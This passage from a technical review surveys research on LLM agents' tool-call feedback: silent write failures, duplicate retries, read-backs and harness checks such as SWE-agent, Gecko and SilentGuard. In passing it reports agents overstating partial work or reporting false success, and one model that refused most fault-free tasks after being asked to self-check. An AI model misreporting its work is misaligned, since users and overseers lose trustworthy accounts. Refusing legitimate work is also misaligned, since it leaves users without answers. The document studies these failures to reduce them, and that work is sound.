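The 27.8-point reduction in wrong claims is an average across three models with different results. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious. Duplicates also fell less for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the recovery results were the same for all three. Wang uses these differences only to interpret the results, partly because they are based on eight groups of tasks.

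The zero may understate how much the evidence helps a cautious model, because a count of wrong claims probably doesn't reflect the benefit of resolving uncertainty. An agent that says "I couldn't confirm the refund" hasn't made a false claim, but its user would still rather know whether the refund went through.

Evidence about the state helped more when the response overstated a partly completed change, as when a service imports 47 of 50 contacts and reports success. In 27 such pairs, the evidence improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points (interval 25.9 to 77.8). This was a secondary test, so the result deserves somewhat less weight.

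### Better information or a safer tool?

The two largest reductions in the table probably come more from safer tools than from better-informed agents. If a tool makes retries harmless, retrying doesn't create a duplicate, whatever the agent believes. A guarded write can stop an agent from overwriting a colleague's edit that it doesn't know about.

The test of wrong final claims comes closest to testing an effect report, because it gives the agent evidence about the actual state. But Wang treats checking the state as one mechanism and structured output as the format for reporting what the check finds, and says the evidence for structured output alone is weaker. A developer who only changes "ok" to `{"status": "ok"}` shouldn't expect a 27.8-point improvement.

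Wang also says the faults were chosen to activate the mechanisms, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. If one write in a hundred lost its response, for example, cutting the rate of duplicates after such a fault by 56.9 points would prevent about six duplicates per thousand writes. That could easily justify the work for payments, but perhaps not for notes.

### What SWE-agent's edit command added

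In 2024, Yang and colleagues removed or altered parts of SWE-agent's interface one at a time, including the feedback it gives after an edit. They ran the agent with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug reports from real Python projects and counted a task as solved if the project's tests passed afterwards.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full version: the edit command shows 100 lines of the updated file and rejects invalid code | 18.0% |
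| Edit command without the check for invalid code | 15.0% |
| Edit command with a view of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Edit command with a view of the whole file | 12.7% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

Without the edit command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use shell tools such as `sed`, which changes text by pattern. Yang and colleagues call these "silent operations" and think the lack of feedback confused the model. The result is consistent with this explanation. The version without an edit command did no better than the plain shell, even though it still had SWE-agent's other tools.

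But the edit command also made it easier to replace several lines at once, and some or all of the 7.7 points could have come from that. The comparison didn't include an edit command that makes the same changes but prints nothing, so it can't separate the effect of easier editing from the effect of the printed result. The check for invalid code also does more than give feedback, because it prevents the bad edit as well as reporting it. Its 3.0 points amount to nine tasks out of 300, so chance could explain much of the difference.

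Agents did worse when the file view showed the whole file than when it showed 100 lines, which suggests that more text isn't always better. Knowing about a failure also didn't always let an agent fix it. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% once the first try had failed. Part of that drop is probably because harder edits fail more often.

### The same team's simpler agent

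The SWE-agent project later released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the shell and whose core is about 100 lines of code. According to the project's page, much of the 2024 emphasis on special interfaces is "not needed at all to build a useful agent" now that models are more capable. The page reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. The SWE-bench site uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms.

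The 74% and the earlier 18% come from different models and tasks, so they can't show which interface is better. The project's stated aim is an agent that works "nearly as well" as the original. A proper comparison would run the same recent model in both harnesses.

The simple agent shows that a capable model can fix many bugs without a special edit command that displays the result. The model can print the edited file or run the tests, and a failing test often reveals an edit that didn't work.

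However, SWE-bench scores only the final code, not whether an agent's beliefs about side effects are true. If an agent overwrote a user's notes while fixing a bug and then reported that it had changed nothing else, the tests would still pass. An agent could also hold a false belief for ten steps, discover the mistake and get full marks. So the 2024 gains don't show that better feedback made SWE-agent's beliefs more accurate.

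Code is also a favourable setting, because the agent can normally read every file it changes and rerun the tests as often as needed.

mini-SWE-agent even adds one uninformative result of its own. It runs each command in a separate process, so a `cd` command by itself succeeds, prints nothing and has no effect on the next command. In return, the agent doesn't have to remember where earlier commands left it. It also keeps its whole history in context. That reduced SWE-agent's score from 18.0% to 15.0% in 2024, which is another reason not to treat the old figures as rules for current models.

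### Rehearsing a plan in Gecko

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, tested giving agents fuller feedback before they change anything real. Gecko is a simulator that stands in for the tools while a model works out its plan:

1. The model proposes a tool call, and Gecko checks the arguments. Fixed rules catch missing fields and wrong types. A helper model looks for subtler mistakes, such as a company's name where the tool needs its stock symbol.
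2. If the call passes, a helper model writes a plausible result.
3. A helper model updates a written summary of the state. If the cart had three apples and the call removed one, the summary now lists two.
4. At the end of the attempt, a judge model compares the evidence with a checklist based on the user's request, and either accepts the plan or lists what is missing.
5. After a rejection, the planning model can try again from the same starting state, up to three times in the main tests. An accepted plan goes into the prompt of an agent that uses the real tools.

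In one example, the user wants a folder called `temp` inside `document`, but the first attempt creates it next to `document`. The simulated state shows the mistake, the judge rejects the plan, and the second attempt puts the folder in the right place.

The method improved every model that Zhang and colleagues tested on BFCLv3, which covers many kinds of tool call, and on the retail and airline tasks of tau2-bench.

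| Model | BFCLv3 | With Gecko | tau2-bench | With Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

On BFCLv3's tasks with several rounds of requests, GPT-4o improved by 11 points, and Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the simulator to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full Gecko | 72.0% |
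| No check of the arguments | 70.5% |
| No summary of the state | 68.0% |
| No verdict from the judge | 61.5% |
| No Gecko | 61.0% |

Removing the summary of the state reduced the gain by 4 points, a little over a third. This only approximates the summary's share, because the parts depend on each other. In particular, the judge uses the summary to reach its verdict. The three losses therefore add up to 16 points, more than the total gain.

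Without the judge, Gecko accepted any attempt that included a tool call, so the model rarely got a reason to revise its plan. Simulated results and a summary of the state then added only half a point. The summary therefore seems to have helped mainly because the judge compared it with the user's goal and listed what was missing.

The quality of the summary also mattered. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote it, the score fell to 68.0%, the same as with no summary.

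Some of the gain may come from more computation, since Gecko used about 109,000 tokens per task and GPT-4o alone used 30,000. But taking a majority vote among five attempts used 129,000 tokens and reached only 66.0%, so the feedback itself probably helped too.

All this helps an agent choose the right calls, but gives it little information about what the real calls do. Gecko uses a language model to predict the state. The model is instructed to return success for simulated writes unless that would contradict something already established, and not to invent conflicts. Gecko would catch the misspelt field `phnoe` if the tool's schema listed the allowed fields. But it wouldn't reveal that a folder missing from its predicted state already existed in the real service. Nor would it reveal that the service had shortened a note, unless the tool's description mentioned a limit.

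The judge also makes mistakes. It accepted one in eight failed attempts, even when it had results from the benchmark's real tools.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary how much information a write tool returns to the agent while keeping the write itself the same, although a more thorough search might find one. Measuring the effect of fuller text by itself would require such an experiment.

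Some studies come close to testing whether fuller results change what agents believe and do. Pakhomov and colleagues switched the message after a database write between success and failure, which tests how agents respond to a different reported outcome but not to more detail. In Receipt's main test, a full report did better than a bare notice, but the report didn't cover what a program had changed. The large effect of signalling a failure was found in tests of lookups.

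*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested agents with tools that fetch or compute information. Agents had the same prompt and tools in every condition and received faithful feedback, misleading feedback or none. Faithful feedback helped, but persistently misleading feedback left agents worse off than no feedback. This suggests that a test of writes should include all three conditions. If the result also holds for writes, it is another reason for tools to return "not checked" rather than echo the request.

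*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) altered the results agents got from a web search, a helper model and a program that runs code. Some agents questioned the altered result, and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the wrong answer without a warning. An experiment should therefore measure an agent's beliefs separately from its final report.

The two-file example would make a good test. The agent has to move `a.txt` and `b.txt` into `project`, using a tool that always behaves like `mv`. Researchers would vary two things independently:

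- whether `project` is missing, a folder or an existing file;
- whether the tool returns nothing, "success", an echo or an effect report.

Researchers could add a version of the tool result that is as long as the effect report but full of irrelevant facts, to test whether length alone makes agents more careful.

After the first move, the researchers could copy the run and ask the copy where `a.txt` is now, since asking the original might prompt it to check. The original would continue, and they would record whether it made the second move, whether any content was lost, and what it told the user. The runs in which `project` is a folder matter as much as the others, because a report that makes agents stop when nothing is wrong is also a problem.

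The two versions differ only in the effect report when the folder is missing, so the experiment would show how often models use that information. Detecting a fall in false reports from 10% to 5% would take about 430 runs of each version, by a standard sample-size calculation. That many runs would be affordable, and using disposable folders would avoid putting anyone's files at risk.

The researchers should run the test both with and without a tool that lists files. An agent that can list the folder may discover the mistake whatever `move_file` returns, so a fuller result might only save it a tool call. Without such a tool, the agent can only learn about the mistake from the `move_file` result.

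## When should an agent or its harness check the state again?

Reading the state back takes a little time and a few tokens, so it is worth doing when an unseen failure is likely enough or harmful enough. An agent can also carry on after learning that a check has failed, so it matters whether the agent or the harness decides what happens next.

### One read-back from start to finish

Suppose a disk is nearly full, and an agent plans to copy `report.xlsx` to a backup drive and then delete the original.

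1. The agent settles on a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true if the copy worked. Here, `/backup/report.xlsx` must have the same contents as the original.
2. It runs `cp`, which prints nothing and returns zero.
3. It runs `cmp report.xlsx /backup/report.xlsx`, a read-only command that compares the two files.
4. It decides whether the postcondition holds, doesn't hold or remains uncertain, as it would if the backup drive stopped responding.
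5. It deletes the original only if the postcondition holds.

`cmp` also prints nothing when the files match, but its empty output is informative because it prints a message if they differ or one is missing. `ls /backup` would be a weaker check because, if the agent had used `cp -n` and the command had left an older backup in place, `ls` would still show a file with the right name.

The read has to come before the deletion. Afterwards, it could only tell the agent that the report was gone.

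### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the probability that a write failed without any sign of it, *d* the probability that the check catches such a failure, *H* the harm that catching it prevents, and *c* the price of the read. The check can also raise a false alarm. Let *f* be the probability that it reports a failure when the write worked, and *A* the harm if the agent acts on that. The check is worth making when

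$$p\,d\,H > c + (1-p)\,f\,A$$

Suppose that 1% of writes fail without the agent noticing, and that a read costs one cent and catches 90% of those failures. A false alarm does no harm if it only makes the agent repeat a copy or a note. But suppose also that the read wrongly reports 1% of saved invoices as missing. The agent then sends a duplicate of each one, and each duplicate costs 20 dollars to sort out.

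| Write | Harm prevented (dollars) | Expected saving (cents) | False alarms (cents) | Net value of the read (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before deleting the original | 100 | 90 | 0 | +89 |
| Note that the user could retype | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Invoice | 50 | 45 | 20 | +24 |

An agent seldom knows how often a tool fails silently, but it often doesn't need to know this to decide whether to check. With these numbers, checking the backup is worthwhile if the copy fails silently more than about once in 9,000 times, while checking the note is worthwhile only if the failure rate is above about one in 45. The harm from a silent failure is usually easier to estimate than its probability, so it is probably the better guide.

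An agent can save calls by checking several writes with one read. For example, if it moves ten files into a folder, it can list the folder once at the end. But a late check may come too late to prevent a loss. In the two-file example, the second move overwrites the first file, so the agent has to check between the two moves. A reasonable compromise is to check before any step that the agent can't undo.

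### Reading before the write

An agent should sometimes check the state before changing it. For example, if it reads an order before changing the delivery address, it can see whether the order has already shipped, and it will have the old address if it needs to restore it.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, made this a rule in EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop. Each tool has a label for its effect: "pure" for a calculation, "read", "write" for a change that the agent can correct later, or "destructive" for one that it can't. The tool's definition also specifies whether repeating a call is harmless and which records the tool reads and changes. With this information, a program can replay an agent's calls and test three rules without a person or a model as judge:

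- The user confirmed every destructive call beforehand.
- The agent never repeated a write that isn't safe to repeat.
- The agent read each record before changing it.

The researchers trained small open models on examples of good office work. One of them, Qwen3-4B, improved from completing 53% of the office tasks to 99%. In the shop, whose tools weren't in the training examples, it improved from 74% to 83%. But the habit of reading first didn't carry over well. On tasks that required a new delivery address, success fell from 88% before training to between 38% and 45% afterwards, because the models skipped reading the order.

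These models didn't have access to the labels. In another version, the researchers wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names during training. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds fell only from 24 to 19, compared with 7 for the untrained model. Larger models may make better use of labels. But a harness could also apply a rule such as "read the record first" itself, so the model wouldn't need to.

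### Checking before a retry

The case for a check is unusually clear after a timeout, because the agent has direct evidence that the outcome is uncertain. But agents don't always wait to find out what happened. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading models repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that looks at the state before it retries. When the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a verifier, a read-only piece of code that somebody has written for that particular action. The verifier gives one of three answers:

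| Answer | Meaning | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| true | the postcondition holds | reports success |
| false | it doesn't hold | tries again, with the same idempotency key |
| unknown | the verifier can't tell | waits and checks again |

The wrapper needs "unknown" because a service may return an old copy of its data just after a change. If the verifier returned "false" whenever it couldn't find an invoice, the wrapper would send a second one. A missing invoice may never have been saved or may not be visible yet, so the verifier needs other information to choose between "false" and "unknown", such as how long the service usually takes to show a change or how recent the copy is.

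Because an invoice can be only partly saved, the verifier checks that the row exists and has the right number and amount. A program can't work out these conditions from the request, so a developer has to write them for each action.

The experiments used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in a simulated service. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The researchers ran 25 trials of each combination below.

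| Task | Faults | Runs with a duplicate, plain retry | Runs with a duplicate, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | high | 76% | 20% |

With many faults, the wrapper also raised the completion rate for customer tasks from 64% to 100%. For invoice tasks, the rate was at least 96% with or without the wrapper, so a benchmark that measured only completion would have missed most of the duplicates.

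The paper describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but by its own figures the low and medium customer comparisons just miss the usual 5% threshold. The baseline was also easy to beat, because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the keys.

In a separate test of the customer task, an agent that only retried completed about 58% of tasks and made duplicates in 42% of runs. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% and made duplicates in about 20%. An agent that did both completed about 72% and made duplicates in about 28%. Checking therefore seems to matter more than retrying, at least with these faults.

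The published procedure accepts a reported success without checking, so it wouldn't catch a service that returns "success" for an invoice it never saved. It also returns "failure" if it runs out of attempts while the answer is still "unknown", even though the write may have worked.

### Who acts on a failed check

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) compared responses to a failed check. Their experiments used queries, not writes, but are the best evidence so far on whether the model or the harness should decide.

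Their system, SilentGuard, looks for contradictions in a service's answers. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. The harness sends two more queries and tests whether

$$N(\text{tumour, passed}) + N(\text{tumour, not passed}) = N(\text{tumour})$$

If 90 of 120 tumour samples passed the quality filter, queries for the samples that passed, the samples that failed and all samples should return 90, 30 and 120. If the service ignores the filter, all three queries return 120, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. The harness can use this mismatch to detect that the first answer is unreliable, but not to find the right one.

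When a check like this fails, SilentGuard repeats the query once. If the check fails again, the harness removes the number from the result and tells the model that it couldn't verify the count. If the model reports an unverified number anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined. SilentGuard also uses less certain checks, based on patterns in earlier good responses. When one of those fails, it only adds a warning.

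Repeating a query is safe, but a harness shouldn't repeat a write in the same way. In one of the researchers' tests, a rule that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

Of 15 public research services tested, 11 had at least one silent fault. Ten returned the full, unfiltered count when the researchers got a filter's name slightly wrong. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three services ignored a valid filter because its value contained a typo, and 6 of 14 returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

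To compare responses to a failed check, the researchers built a test service and introduced faults that persisted however often the agent asked. The table shows the share of runs with a wrong answer:

| Model | No check | Warning | Number withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% |
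| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 1.4% |

The warnings lowered the open models' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the models usually gave the number anyway. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong answers after a warning fell to 18.2% on average, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the number, no model gave wrong answers more than 4% of the time.

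When asked to run the check itself, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in only 2.5% of faulty runs, but its accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 98.6% to 29.2%, probably because it refused to answer most of them. With SilentGuard, it answered all the fault-free tasks correctly.

Withholding a number prevents a false report but doesn't produce the right answer. Under faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest became "cannot be determined". Agents recovered much better when the harness could show them what to fix. In tests on nine real services, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. The harness checked each filter name against the service's official list and returned an error if the name wasn't on it. This raised the open models' correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

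Dip and colleagues also tried a repair in which the harness worked out the count another way. On the faults this repair was designed for, it gave far more correct answers than withholding. Withholding was preferable only if one wrong answer did more than about 44 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. On new kinds of fault, that threshold dropped to 0.8, and 49 of the repaired counts were wrong but marked as verified.

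The researchers list reading back a write as a possible check but didn't test it. In principle, a harness could hold back the word "success" until a read-back passes, as SilentGuard holds back a number. The results for warnings suggest that this would work more reliably than adding "this write may have failed" to the tool result.

### The case for trusting the confirmation

Some agents check too much. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes DualPM, a memory system in which a model reviews finished tasks and writes lessons for later ones. In simulated file tasks, an agent ran `ls` even though the output of `cp` and `rm` had already confirmed that they worked. The lesson written from this was to trust explicit confirmations and check further only after an error, an ambiguous response or specific evidence of failure. Under this lesson, `None`, Python's value for "nothing", counts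 as a confirmation if it comes from a successful write or create command.

This is sensible if the tools report their failures reliably, but the paper has little evidence about the lesson itself because the researchers didn't measure its effect separately. With all its lessons, DualPM completed 67.3% of the 50 file tasks, compared with 64.0% for the agent without memory and 76.0% for the best competing memory system. The gain over no memory was less than two tasks.

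The way DualPM learns also favours fewer checks, because the reviewing model sees only what the agent saw. A check that finds nothing wrong looks like a wasted step in the record, but when a write silently fails and the agent skips the check, the record may show nothing unusual. Such a system can therefore easily learn that checks are wasteful, but it has trouble learning when they are needed.

EffectWorld has a similar bias. It treats re-reading after a write as waste, and its optimizer removes a read only if the final state stays the same without it. That is correct in a simulated world where writes work as defined, but a model trained there probably gets no examples of re-reading that reveals a silent failure.

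*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite advice. Its main agent operates a desktop through screenshots and can hand some work to a second agent that writes code. The researchers instruct the main agent to "NEVER trust code agent output alone" and to inspect the changed files on screen before it finishes, but they don't report how much this instruction helps.

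The two rules apply to different kinds of evidence. `cp` is an ordinary program with known behaviour, while a coding agent's report is a language model's account of its own work and may be a false success. Trusting a confirmation is reasonable when the tool is known to report its failures and a mistake would be easy to fix, or when a later step, such as running a program's tests, would expose the mistake. Checking makes more sense when the confirmation comes from another model or could be an echo, or when the next step is irreversible.

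`None` is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the function. Like any silent result, it is good evidence of success only if the function reliably reports failures. An agent that learned to trust `None` from one file tool could therefore lose data when using another that fails silently.

### When the read-back is wrong

A read-back is another tool call, and its result can also mislead, often because it comes from an old copy of the data. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn in their system's instructions that an open application may keep showing a file as it was before the coding agent changed it. Reloading the file isn't enough, so the agent must close the application and open it again.

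A mistaken check can make an agent repeat work. In one example, the user wanted to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". The agent failed to verify the coding agent's changes, concluded that the coding agent had failed, and began doing the task by hand. In another run, it verified the changes and finished. Hiding the same rows twice is harmless, but the same mistake could lead an agent to pay an invoice twice.

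An agent can also look in the wrong place. Suppose a file tool saves `notes.txt` in the project folder, but the shell starts in the user's home folder. `ls notes.txt` will then report that the file is missing, although the write worked. Using the full path in both calls would prevent this.

A more serious problem is that an agent can make the same mistake in the read as in the write. In the website task where GPT-5 worked in the wrong folder, running `ls index.html` there would have listed the page and made the agent more confident that its work was correct. Likewise, an agent that changes customer 24's phone number instead of customer 42's will find the new number if it reads customer 24's record again.

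Dip and colleagues replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers that remained with SilentGuard on real services, to see whether the count check would have caught them. It would have caught 8. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped a condition, leaving only one, so the check didn't apply. In the other 38, the service's results were consistent with one another, but the agent had sent the wrong query, for example by typing plain words where the service needed a field name.

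A read-back is more independent if it starts from the user's request instead of the arguments of the write. If the user asked for a change to Ana Silva's phone number, the agent can search for her by name afterwards. This may take an extra call, and there may be two customers called Ana Silva. But if the agent changed somebody else's record, the search will show her old number.
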